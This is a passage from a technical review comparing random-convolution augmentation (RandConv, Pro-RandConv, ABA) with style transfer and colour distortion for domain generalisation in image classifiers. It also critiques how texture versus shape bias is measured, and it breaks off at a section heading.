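Adding random contrast to RandConv's single filter improved accuracy on digits. With the repeated filter, adding both contrast and offsets lowered accuracy on digits without smoothing but raised it with smoothing. Choi and colleagues explain that because digit images are small, repeated filtering already changes them a lot, and further changes damage them. Smoothing made little difference on PACS, which has larger images. Differences of half a point mean little in these results, since the same-weights version scores 68.4% on single-source PACS in the main paper and 67.9% in the supplement.

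In a separate test on labelling every pixel of street scenes, leaving out the offsets improved the results. The offsets move the edges of objects but not the correct labels.

### Results on digits

Choi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and reran RandConv in their own set-up. It averaged 74.8%, slightly above the 72.9% that Xu and colleagues published.

| Training method | SVHN (%) | MNIST-M (%) | SYNTH (%) | USPS (%) | Average (%) |
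|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.5 | 54.9 | 42.3 | 78.2 | 52.0 |
| RandConv, rerun | 61.7 | 84.5 | 67.9 | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Repeated filter, same weights | 65.7 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 94.0 | 78.3 |
| Pro-RandConv | 69.7 | 82.3 | 79.8 | 93.7 | 81.4 |

Pro-RandConv probably improves on RandConv because it trains the network on more varied digit shapes, not because it randomises texture better. It did two points worse than RandConv on MNIST-M, where the digits have photographic backgrounds, but 8 to 12 points better on the other three collections. Choi and colleagues note that the digits in those three have very different shapes from MNIST's. Repeated filtering can thicken and soften pen strokes, and the offsets bend them. The offsets can't be the main cause of the improvement on USPS, because the plain repeated filter did just as well there without them.

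The supplement nevertheless describes Pro-RandConv as better than RandConv in all domains, including MNIST-M. That comparison uses RandConv's published scores, and Xu and colleagues tested on a 10,000-image version of MNIST-M instead of the usual 9,001 images. On the larger version, Pro-RandConv and RandConv scored about the same, at 87.7% and 87.8%. The choice of version alone changed Pro-RandConv's score by more than five points.

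### Results on photographs and drawings

On PACS, the improvement is much smaller. A ResNet-18 trained on one domain and tested on the other three averaged 68.9% with Pro-RandConv, 67.5% with RandConv and 63.2% with ordinary training. Pro-RandConv's lead over RandConv was 3.0 points for networks trained on sketches and 2.1 for cartoons, but only 0.4 for photographs and 0.1 for paintings. The lead was therefore smallest for the training images with the richest natural textures, where a texture shortcut is most likely.

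Even this lead may have little to do with the filters. Pro-RandConv trains on both the original and the altered version of each image in every step, while RandConv uses only one of them for each batch. When Choi and colleagues used Pro-RandConv's filters with RandConv's rule, the PACS average fell to 67.65%, compared with 67.50% for RandConv. On digits, the average stayed at 81.1%, so the filters clearly matter there. The comparison is not quite equal, because RandConv kept its consistency loss and Pro-RandConv has none.

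RandAugment reached 68.3% on PACS in the same experiments, more than RandConv and almost as much as Pro-RandConv. On digits, it was 15 points behind Pro-RandConv.

With three training domains, the columns show accuracy on the domain left out:

| Training method | Photo (%) | Art (%) | Cartoon (%) | Sketch (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 81.5 | 80.1 | 68.4 | 81.5 |
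| RandConv, rerun | 93.7 | 80.2 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| Pro-RandConv | 96.2 | 83.2 | 81.1 | 76.7 | 84.3 |

RandConv did worse than ordinary training on three of the four targets, and its average was higher only because it gained 9.5 points on sketches. Pro-RandConv beat ordinary training on all four, although RandConv was slightly better on sketches. Pro-RandConv also avoids RandConv's loss of accuracy on new images from the training domain. In the single-source experiments, that accuracy was 95.4% after ordinary training, 92.8% with RandConv and 95.5% with Pro-RandConv.

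RandConv looks weaker in these reruns than in the original experiments. With ResNet-18 and ordinary pretraining, Xu and colleagues measured a gain of 4.0 points, from 76.0% to 80.0%. Choi and colleagues got 81.5% from ordinary training, and RandConv added only one point to that. Better ordinary training therefore seems to provide some of the benefit first attributed to random filters.

The gains with ResNet-50, a larger network, were almost the same as with ResNet-18. The averages were 85.6% for ordinary training, 86.6% for RandConv and 88.3% for Pro-RandConv.

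Choi and colleagues also compared the two methods on OfficeHome and VLCS, which combines four photograph collections with five shared classes. Across three datasets, three networks, and training on one or several domains, Pro-RandConv scored higher in all 18 comparisons. Its lead ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points and was below two points in 16 of them. A lead this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it may come from the difference in how the methods use original images. Choi and colleagues also chose several settings because they gave the best results on digits and PACS, which probably favours their method slightly on those two.

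### Training time

Choi and colleagues timed training on batches of 64 digits:

| Training method | Time per step (ms) | Average accuracy on new digit collections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 52.0 |
| RandConv without consistency loss | 4.7 | 73.7 |
| Repeated filter, same weights | 6.5 | 78.3 |
| Pro-RandConv | 12.0 | 81.4 |
| RandConv with consistency loss | 13.0 | 74.8 |
| PDEN | 31.8 | 73.9 |

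PDEN is an older method that trains a separate network to generate new images. The random filters add only 2% to 3% to the number of multiplications. Most of the extra time comes from the consistency loss in RandConv and from setting up the random offsets in Pro-RandConv. The plain repeated filter needs neither and gives most of the benefit in about half the time of Pro-RandConv. The digit network is very small, so these proportions may differ for a large network on large images.

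None of these methods slows the finished classifier, which receives ordinary images and took 0.53 ms in every case.

### Filters trained to mislead the classifier

RandConv and Pro-RandConv draw their filters regardless of how often the classifier misclassifies the resulting images. An adversarial method adjusts the filters until the classifier makes more mistakes, then trains the classifier on the resulting images. *Adversarial Bayesian Augmentation for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (Cheng, Gokhale and Yang, 2023) combines the two approaches. Its method, ABA, stores a mean and a standard deviation for each filter weight rather than a single fixed value.

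At each training step, ABA starts from new random means and standard deviations and adjusts them ten times to increase the classifier's loss. A penalty keeps them close to RandConv's weight distribution. ABA then draws two filters from the adjusted distribution and trains the classifier on the two altered images, with a consistency loss across these images and the original. Each adjustment requires a forward and backward pass through the classifier, so a step takes far more computation than with purely random filters.

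The comparison includes ALT, an earlier adversarial method that adjusts fixed weights instead of a distribution. With a single filter layer, the averages were:

| Method | Digits (%) | PACS, one source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RandConv | 72.9 | 60.3 |
| ALT | 70.2 | 61.9 |
| ABA | 74.6 | 64.6 |

ALT did worse than random filters on digits and slightly better on PACS, so making the filters difficult is not enough by itself. One possible reason is that ALT's filters are less varied. Cho and Chunara show that choosing uniformly from a fixed list of alterations maximises entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is, and that favouring some alterations lowers it. But entropy doesn't measure how different the alterations look, so their result is not enough to determine which filters are better. ABA's penalty and random draws should preserve some of the variety that ALT loses.

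ABA's lead on digits is doubtful. RandConv was ahead by 9 points on MNIST-M and almost 6 on SVHN, while ABA was ahead by 13 on USPS and 8 on SYNTH. Cheng and colleagues appear to have copied the RandConv scores from Xu and colleagues. ABA's networks trained for the same number of steps as RandConv's but on batches of 512 digits instead of 32, so they processed 16 times as many images. In Cheng and colleagues' results, AugMix, a mixture of standard alterations, also reached 96.1% on USPS while averaging only 54.6% overall. The high USPS scores may therefore come from the set-up rather than ABA's filters. The two groups may also have used different versions of MNIST-M, which would put ABA at a disadvantage.

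The PACS result is stronger evidence for ABA, though RandConv's average there varied by 2.5 points between runs. ABA was ahead when trained on three of the four domains and slightly behind when trained on the fourth, sketches. Stacking three layers raised ABA's averages to 76.6% on digits and 66.4% on PACS, and five layers did no better.

Cheng and colleagues also tested on Living17, which contains 17 animal groups. The network trains on two subtypes of each group and is tested on two others. The training and test images are all photographs, so surface texture is probably still a useful clue. Ordinary training scored 71.0% on the new subtypes, RandConv 61.2% and five-layer ABA 72.5%. RandConv also lost more than eight points on the subtypes used in training, which suggests that its filters made the task too hard to learn well. The team did no tuning for this dataset, so a milder version of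 RandConv might have lost less.

### Can the scores be compared across papers?

Cheng and colleagues did not test ABA against Pro-RandConv, and the scores from separate papers can't replace such a test. Three papers give results for RandConv on single-source PACS with ResNet-18:

| Paper | Ordinary (%) | RandConv (%) | Gain from RandConv | Best version of the paper's own method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
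| Cheng and colleagues | 54.28 | 60.34 | 6.06 | 66.36 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57.80 | 62.69 | 4.89 | 69.46 |
| Choi and colleagues | 63.15 | 67.50 | 4.35 | 68.88 |

Ordinary training in the last row scored higher than RandConv in the other two rows. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method has the highest score, but ABA has the largest gain over ordinary training in its own table. RandConv's gain is fairly stable, at four to six points, so it is better supported than any ranking of the newer methods.

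Later work has mostly moved away from redesigning the filters. *Causality-inspired Latent Feature Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization* (2024) alters the features inside the network instead of the image, and reports better results than methods that alter images. Its scores for Pro-RandConv are identical to the published ones, so they are probably copied and don't provide an independent test.

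*PEER pressure* (2025) keeps simple random augmentation and changes the training, using one model to regularise another. It reports higher accuracy than several methods that learn their augmentations, including PDEN. Cho and Chunara also left the alterations unchanged and improved random augmentation by averaging model weights. They argue that random augmentation is attractive for large models because adversarial methods need extra passes through the model at every step.

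Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* that classifiers trained on altered images, as in these methods, do well on new domains that resemble those images and poorly on others. RandConv's large gains on sketches and losses on the other PACS targets fit this description. Heidari and colleagues' method groups standard alterations, such as blur and colour jitter, into artificial domains. An additional network summarises the style of each batch and rescales the classifier's features to suit it, so the classifier adapts to changes in style instead of having to ignore them.

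## How does random convolution compare with style transfer and other ways of changing texture?

Random convolution helps about as much as style transfer on sketches, but less on paintings and cartoons. Style transfer can add brush strokes and other patterns that were not in the photograph, whereas a random filter only alters the patterns already there. Random convolution is simpler to run because it needs no style images or second network. Ordinary colour changes, blur and noise are just as simple and provide a large share of the benefit.

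### Stylised ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylised ImageNet by rendering each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. One elephant might have thick swirling strokes and another flat patches of colour. Because the choice of painting doesn't depend on the label, the new texture doesn't help a classifier predict it.

They used a fast style-transfer method called adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which has three steps:

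1. A trained network, the encoder, turns the photograph and the painting into features. These are grids of numbers called channels, and each channel records where a certain colour or pattern occurs.
2. In every channel, the program shifts and rescales the photograph's values until they have the same mean and standard deviation as the painting's.
3. A second network, the decoder, turns the adjusted features back into an image.

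The formula for the second step is

AdaIN(*a*, *b*) = σ(*b*) × (*a* − μ(*a*)) / σ(*a*) + μ(*b*)

Here *a* is a channel of the photograph, *b* is the same channel of the painting, μ is the mean over positions and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the photograph's channel contains the values 1, 1, 3 and 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the painting's channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 3. The new values are 7, 7, 13 and 13. The high values are still in the same places, which preserves the layout, but the channel's mean and standard deviation now match the painting's. If this channel responds to brush strokes, the decoder will tend to produce more of them. Unlike a random convolution, the encoder and decoder are nonlinear, so they can create patterns that the photograph lacked.

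Stylisation removes most of the local evidence about the label. The BagNet limited to 9-by-9-pixel squares had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% when it was trained on stylised images and tested on new ones. An unrestricted ResNet-50 trained on stylised images reached 79.0% on new stylised images and 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training, while a ResNet-50 trained on photographs reached only 16.4% on stylised images. Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

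The effect on accuracy depended on how Geirhos and colleagues combined the two kinds of image. The detection score below measures how well a system built on the network finds and outlines objects in a different collection of photographs. A lower corruption error is better.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Detection score | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
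| Stylised images | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on stylised images alone lowered accuracy by 16 points and did not improve the average corruption error. The network did better on noise but worse on blur, with the error for out-of-focus images rising from 74.7 to 88.8. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain too much sharp detail, which teaches the network to rely on crisp edges. Training on both stylised images and photographs worked much better. Further training on photographs then restored the lost accuracy but removed about 60% of the improvement on corruptions. All the stylised networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so the final network's 0.6-point lead over ordinary training may simply come from training for longer.

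### Styles from other training images

Each photograph in Stylised ImageNet appears in only one style because the whole collection was repainted before training. In *StyleAugment*, Chun and Park (2021) object to this lack of variety and argue that paintings differ so much from photographs that the repainted images often lose their content. Their method takes the style from another photograph in the same training batch and pairs the images afresh at every step. For example, a dog might take on the pattern of a butterfly while keeping the label "dog". The network trains on the original and stylised images together.

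Chun and Park tested this with ResNet-18 on ImageNet-9, which has 54,600 training photographs in nine broad classes. The last column gives accuracy on photographs with a blanked-out square in the middle.

| Training method | Ordinary photographs (%) | Corrupted photographs (%) | Partly hidden photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 54.2 | 71.3 |
| Stylised ImageNet | 88.4 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
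| StyleAugment | 93.8 | 65.3 | 73.0 |

StyleAugment's lead over Stylised ImageNet does not prove that photographs are a better source of styles than paintings, because StyleAugment also uses new styles at every step and keeps the original images in training. Keeping the originals made a large difference by itself in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments. Chun and Park also took the first two networks from an earlier study. On the full ImageNet collection, StyleAugment lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 73.8% but raised accuracy on corrupted photographs from 36.2% to 43.6%. Chun and Park attribute part of the drop to leaving out the usual colour augmentation.

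Chun and Park also separated colour from texture by replacing AdaIN with photorealistic style transfer, which changes colour and lighting but preserves edges. Accuracy on corrupted photographs dropped from 65.3% to 57.0%, not far above ordinary training, while accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly. Similarly, RandConv filters that only recoloured the image hardly helped on corrupted digits. Robustness to noise and blur therefore seems to need changes in fine detail as well as colour.

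In *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021) restyled training images using other images in the same batch to improve domain generalisation. Each batch held 32 images from each of the three training domains, so the style applied to a photograph could come from a cartoon or another photograph. They also trained the style-transfer network only on images from these domains. On PACS, stylisation raised ResNet-18's average accuracy from 78.5% to 84.3% and AlexNet's from 71.8% to 77.3%. AlexNet reached 78.1% with a style-transfer network trained on large outside collections of photographs and paintings, but this 0.8-point difference is within the variation between runs.

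The benefit was much smaller where the domains differed less in style. On OfficeHome the average rose by 1.4 points, nearly all from clipart. On VLCS, where every domain consists of photographs, the average fell by 0.2 points. The VLCS collections differ mainly in camera, lighting and viewpoint, and stylisation does not reproduce those differences. Random convolution does not change the viewpoint either, so it should have the same weakness.

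Borrowing styles limits training to the styles in the batch. *Geometric and Textural Augmentation for Domain Gap Reduction*, by Liu, Yang and Hall, removes this limit by generating new styles. Their program summarises the style of each training image as a list of 100 numbers and fits a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in 100 dimensions) to all the lists. It then draws new lists from this distribution and blends each one in equal parts with the style of the image it will alter.

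Liu and colleagues also warped the objects' shapes, using differences in form between training images of the same class. This tests whether a method that varies only texture, such as random convolution, loses much by leaving shapes unchanged. With ResNet-18, average accuracy on PACS was 79.5% with neither warping nor new styles, 83.1% with warping, 86.1% with new styles and 86.6% with both. Warping helped by itself but added only half a point once the textures varied. On digits it added 2.3 points, which fits the earlier finding that bending pen strokes is useful there.

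### How many styles, and which ones?

Eisenhardt and colleagues (2026) compared pools of styles in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*. Their task was segmentation (labelling every pixel of a street scene), so the results may not carry over to classifying whole images. As before, the networks trained on video game scenes and were scored on real photographs by the overlap between predicted and true regions.

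Stylisation with 15 paintings did no better than random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, which take far less work. Giving each image three versions in the same 15 styles helped somewhat. Giving each image one version in a style drawn from 10,000 paintings helped more, and a ResNet-18 network then scored 32.5, compared with 23.1 without stylisation. A wide choice of styles was therefore more useful than repeated use of a few. Random convolution can generate unlimited new filters, but they all produce the same limited kinds of change, so it can't be fairly compared with a large collection of paintings by counting variations.

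The complexity of the paintings' textures made no measurable difference. Eisenhardt and colleagues sorted the paintings by how much of each one was smooth, then drew 10,000 from each of three groups. The overlap scores were 32.10 for low complexity, 32.17 for medium and 32.21 for high, while repeated runs of the same method varied by up to 0.9 points. An earlier study with 15 styles had suggested that complexity matters, but Eisenhardt and colleagues think the effects of individual paintings average out in a large pool.

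Styles from paintings worked better than styles from the video game, or even from the real photographs on which the team tested the networks. This suggests that stylisation helps by making training images more varied, and that the stylised images need not resemble the target domain. Chun and Park's preference for natural styles may therefore be specific to their tests or come from the other differences between the two methods.

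Colour again accounted for much of the benefit. With a ResNet-50 and a different segmentation design, colour changes alone raised the overlap from 31.5 to 37.9. Combining many styles with unaltered images and colour changes, the full recipe, raised it to 40.7. Eisenhardt and colleagues warn that stylisation can damage small objects and erase the difference between classes that differ mainly in texture. In their tests, the overlap for trains, a rare class, fell slightly.

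### Swapping statistics inside the classifier

Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf, in *Permuted AdaIN*, apply the AdaIN formula to the classifier's own features, without producing a new image. At a convolution layer, the program shuffles the batch to pair each image with another one. It then replaces each image's features with

AdaIN(*x*ᵢ, *x*_π(*i*))

where *x*ᵢ stands for the features of image *i*, and π(*i*) is the image that the shuffle π assigns to it. Each channel keeps its spatial pattern but takes on the mean and standard deviation of the same channel for the other image. The label stays that of image *i*. This happens only during training, with a probability of 1% at each layer. In a network with 50 such layers, about 40% of batches would go through at least one swap.

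The method needs no decoder or art collection, and training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took 108 hours with or without it. However, it mainly changes what Nuriel and colleagues call global statistics, such as overall brightness and contrast, and leaves local texture such as fur intact. When they swapped statistics between images inside a network trained to reproduce its input, each picture took on the other image's colours and overall appearance but kept its own fine detail.

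Training with swapped statistics made the networks' features more useful for recognising 64 kinds of surface. The same test showed a slight fall, from 89.2% to 88.7%, for one of Geirhos and colleagues' networks, which was trained on both photographs and stylised images. The methods differed more in robustness to noise. Swapping statistics reduced the error on one common type of noise only from 80 to 78, compared with 66 for training on both kinds of image.

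Even so, swapping statistics made ResNet-50 more accurate on sketches and corrupted images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 24.5% to 26.0%, and its mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 72.8. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also rose, from 77.1% to 77.7%. A classifier can therefore become somewhat more robust while still recognising textures well.

The statistics had to come from real images. When Nuriel and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, fell to 57.3%, compared with 77.8% for their method and 76.1% for ordinary training. Random convolution also uses random numbers but without a similar loss of accuracy, probably in part because it alters only the input and scales its weights to keep pixel values in their usual range.

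### Colour changes, blur and noise

The simplest alternatives are distortions found in any image-processing library. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined how such augmentations affect shape bias. They first tested whether CNNs have a built-in difficulty with shape by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another, such as an H built from many small S's. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. This supports Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that the preference for texture comes from the training data.

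Random cropping, a standard augmentation, increased the preference for texture. It takes a part of the photograph covering 8% to 100% of its area and enlarges it to full size. A small crop of an elephant may contain plenty of skin but no complete outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue. ResNet-50's shape bias was 19.5% after training on random crops and 28.4% after training on central crops, and the other three networks in the comparison showed the same pattern. But random crops also make the training images more varied, and replacing them with central crops lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 70.7%.

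Augmentations that change an image's appearance had the opposite effect. When each was applied alone to half of the training images, blur raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 25.2%, colour distortion raised it to 25.8% and noise raised it to 30.7%. Rotating the images by quarter turns made no difference, which makes sense because rotation leaves a texture largely unchanged.

The effects added up when Hermann and colleagues combined the changes. Each row below keeps all the changes above it.

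| Training method | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Add colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Add blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Add noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Use crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Distort 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Train three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

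Colour distortion alone provided two thirds of the largest gain on sketches, without lowering accuracy on ordinary photographs. The later changes more than doubled shape bias, from 25.8% to 62.2%, but added less than three points on sketches and lowered accuracy on photographs by almost six. On this evidence, shape bias poorly predicts how much a classifier will improve on sketches.

These results also make RandConv look less exceptional. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy on the same sketches by 10.5 points, from 20.2% to 30.7%, while the best mixture of ordinary distortions raised ResNet-50's by 8.5 points. The two gains are only roughly comparable because the networks differ. On the PACS sketches, the colour jitter that Xu and colleagues used gained only half as much as RandConv, but they did not combine it with blur and noise, which might have closed part of the gap. In their tests, a standard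 set of augmentations averaged 67.3% on PACS, compared with 70.5% for RandConv and 69.6% for both together, so adding the ordinary augmentations to RandConv did not help there.

### Random convolution against stylised training

Xu and colleagues compared RandConv with Stylised ImageNet, using AlexNet. They tested the networks on ImageNet-Sketch, then fine-tuned them on PACS in the ordinary way to see which made the better starting point. The first two columns show how often the correct class in ImageNet-Sketch was the network's top answer and how often it was among the top five. The PACS columns show accuracy on paintings, on sketches and averaged over all four domains.

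| Training on ImageNet | Top answer (%) | Top five (%) | PACS art (%) | PACS sketch (%) | PACS average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3 | 21.6 | 60.1 | 55.3 | 66.6 |
| Stylised images | 17.6 | 36.2 | 65.9 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| RandConv, replacing images | 18.1 | 35.4 | 62.6 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| RandConv, mixing | 16.9 | 34.0 | 63.3 | 68.3 | 70.3 |

On ImageNet-Sketch, RandConv had slightly higher top-1 accuracy than the stylised network but slightly lower top-5 accuracy, so neither method was clearly better. The stylised network started from weights already trained on photographs, which Geirhos and colleagues had found to improve results. The RandConv networks started from scratch, but they processed three altered copies of each image at every step. A fair test would give both methods the same starting weights and the same amount of computation.

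Stylised training and RandConv had the same average on PACS, but stylised training was better on paintings and RandConv on sketches. This is consistent with each method helping most on images like those it produces, since the stylised network had trained on imitation paintings.

Other experiments on PACS show a similar division. The table below gives each study's change in accuracy over its own ordinary training, for a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on three domains and tested on the fourth. Liu and colleagues' result is for new styles without warping.

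| Method | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles from the batch (Cappio Borlino and colleagues) | −0.9 | +5.5 | +4.1 | +14.6 | +5.8 |
| Newly drawn styles (Liu and colleagues) | +0.3 | +9.0 | +4.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Swapped statistics (Nuriel and colleagues) | +0.3 | +3.9 | +2.1 | +5.0 | +2.8 |
| RandConv (Xu and colleagues) | −3.1 | +1.5 | −0.2 | +17.6 | +4.0 |
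| RandConv (Choi and colleagues) | −2.1 | −1.3 | −2.1 | +9.5 | +0.9 |
| Pro-RandConv (Choi and colleagues) | +0.4 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +8.3 | +2.8 |

RandConv is competitive only on sketches. Both forms of stylisation gained four points or more on paintings and cartoons, where RandConv gained little or lost accuracy. Pro-RandConv avoided the losses but gained less than two points on either. The most likely reason is that random filters cannot create the textures of paintings and cartoons, such as brush strokes and flat shading. Liu and colleagues' large gain on paintings may be partly due to their style network, which was trained on a collection of paintings, though Cappio Borlino and colleagues used no outside art and still gained 5.5 points.

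The studies' baselines averaged between 76.0% and 81.5%, so differences of one or two points in the table are not meaningful, but the contrast on paintings and cartoons is larger.

### Do other methods still help once stylisation is in use?

Researchers often compare a new training method with ordinary training that uses only crops and mirror images. Cappio Borlino and colleagues instead compared four such methods with ordinary training when all five also used stylised images. One method trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated. DG-MMLD groups images into clusters and makes the features of different clusters more alike. Epi-FCR trains each half of the network with a poorly matched other half, and DDAIG generates images that a second network, trained to recognise domains, misclassifies. The table shows average accuracy on PACS with ResNet-18.

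| Training method | Without stylisation (%) | With stylisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.5 | 84.3 |
| Rotation | 80.6 | 83.8 |
| DG-MMLD | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Epi-FCR | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| DDAIG | 79.7 | 83.6 |

Without stylised images, all four methods beat ordinary training in this test, but none did once they and ordinary training all used such images. With AlexNet on PACS and with ResNet-18 on OfficeHome, some of the methods did worse than ordinary training even without stylisation. When stylisation was added in these two tests, only rotation with AlexNet beat ordinary training, by 0.3 points. A simple augmentation could therefore provide much of what these methods contributed on PACS. The test somewhat disadvantaged DG-MMLD, Epi-FCR and DDAIG, because Cappio Borlino and colleagues kept those methods' original published training settings, which were chosen for training without this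 stylisation.

RandConv was not among the four methods, so adding it to stylised training could still help. The combination is plausible because RandConv does well on sketches and stylisation does well on paintings. But both change colour and surface detail, so their benefits may overlap.

### Choosing a method

Colour distortion is the obvious first choice because it adds almost no computation and provides much of the benefit on sketches. Random convolution is a reasonable next step if the new images are likely to be line drawings or to have very different colours, and no suitable style images are available. Stylisation is worth the extra computation when the new images include paintings, cartoons or other images with rich textures of their own.

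| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandConv | Only the training images | Colour, contrast and fine texture | One small filter layer; three copies of each image if it uses the consistency loss | AlexNet on ImageNet-Sketch: 10.3% to 18.1% |
| Stylised ImageNet | A collection of paintings and a style-transfer network | Colour and texture, with new patterns added and some content lost | Repainting and storing the whole training set | ResNet-50's mean corruption error: 76.7 to 69.3, when trained with photographs as well |
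| Styles from training images | A style-transfer network | Colour and texture, using styles already in the training set | Running the style-transfer network during training | ResNet-18 on PACS: 78.5% to 84.3% |
| Swapped feature statistics | Access to the classifier's layers | Overall colour, brightness and contrast, as represented in the features | No measurable extra training time | ResNet-18 on PACS: 79.7% to 82.5% |
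| Colour distortion, blur, noise and larger crops | A choice of distortions and strengths | Colour and fine detail | Little computation, but 3 to 6 points of ImageNet accuracy once the crops are larger | ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Sketch: 22.4% to 30.9% |

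## How is reliance on texture measured, and does random convolution reduce it?

Random convolution makes a classifier classify images by shape rather than texture more often on the cue-conflict test. But the test can't show whether the classifier has become better at using shape or only worse at using texture. Xu and colleagues tested AlexNet after training it on ImageNet. Its shape bias was 25.4% after ordinary training, 48.2% with the RandConv variant that replaces images, and 54.9% with the mixing variant. They report only this ratio, without separate counts of shape and texture answers.

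Xu's AlexNet baseline is also uncertain. Geirhos and colleagues measured 42.9% for AlexNet, which is 17 points above Xu's baseline and only 5 points below the lower RandConv score. Kim and colleagues measured 26.4%, so Xu's baseline is not unusual, and Geirhos's team probably used a differently trained copy of the network. The comparison within Xu's own experiments is still the fairest one, but two copies of AlexNet can evidently differ on this test by more than half of RandConv's gain.

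### What does the ratio leave out?

Suppose that a network takes the test before and after a change in its training, with these results on 100 images:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15 | 45 | 40 | 25 |
| After, if it uses shape better | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50 |
| After, if it uses texture worse | 15 | 15 | 70 | 50 |

Shape bias doubles in both cases, but in the last row the network recognises no more shapes than before and no longer recognises most of the textures it used to. In a more extreme example from Kim and colleagues, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

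Something close to the last row happens in practice. Kim and colleagues tested networks after adversarial training, which alters each training image very slightly in whatever way misleads the network most. One such ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 74%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 given ordinary training. But it did worse than the ordinary network on a separate test of shape recognition, scoring 0.43 compared with 0.56.

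The cue-conflict test also reduces ImageNet's 1,000 labels to 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat", because there is no rabbit category. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the labels, the CNNs' first choice matched the shape in 4% of images on average and the texture in 21%. It matched neither in about three quarters, so the usual score depends heavily on answers that were not the network's first choice.

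### Are the test images fair?

Burgert and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) raise three objections to the design of the test. One is that style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour as well as texture, so a boat repainted with "chair texture" can contain recognisable parts of chairs. A network that labels the image "chair" may be using colour or local shape.

Their second objection is that the texture fills the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. This gives texture an advantage, because CNNs add up evidence from all over the image. The third is that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape when they were unsure.

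There is good evidence for the second objection. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, painted the background of each cue-conflict image white and left the network unchanged. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. The share of images it assigned to either the shape or the texture class stayed at about 66%, so it had switched from texture answers to shape answers. Shrinking the object to half its width on the white background raised the shape bias further, to 87.7%. Wolff and Wolff explain that texture evidence grows with an object's area and shape evidence with the length of its outline. Halving the width removes three quarters of the textured area but only half of the outline.

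The higher figures are not necessarily more correct, because a white background also makes the outline easier to see. But changing the background moved the score by 45 points with the network's weights unchanged, which is more than RandConv achieved by retraining the network. A shape bias of 55% therefore doesn't mean that a network uses shape for 55% of its decisions in ordinary photographs. Comparisons between networks on the same images are more reliable.

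Wolff and Wolff also trained ResNet-18 on artificial images that each combined two simple features, such as a triangle, a blue circle or a banded patch. The network relied more on the features that covered more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the network relied more on the newly enlarged ones. After accounting for size, they found no general preference for shape, texture or colour. They also found that the more they varied the hue of the blue circle between images, the less the network relied on the circle. This result is encouraging for random convolution, which varies colour and fine texture to make networks rely on them less.

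Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, similarly faded the background to white in steps. They compared each image with one that shared its shape and one that shared its texture, so the network did not need training on labels. A ResNet-50 with random, untrained weights showed a rather strong shape bias at every step. A network can therefore appear shape-biased in this kind of comparison without having learned anything about objects.

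Many of the textures in cue-conflict images are hard to recognise even for people. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these images, participants named the right shape 78% of the time but the right texture only 42% of the time. They also agreed with each other more about shape, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73 compared with 0.29 for texture, where 1 means everyone gives the same answers and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. Shapes can be unclear too, as in one image where elephant texture hides a keyboard. Unclear textures can't by themselves explain why CNNs favour texture, since they should lower the number of texture answers, but they make it hard to know what a change in the score means.

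### Removing one cue at a time

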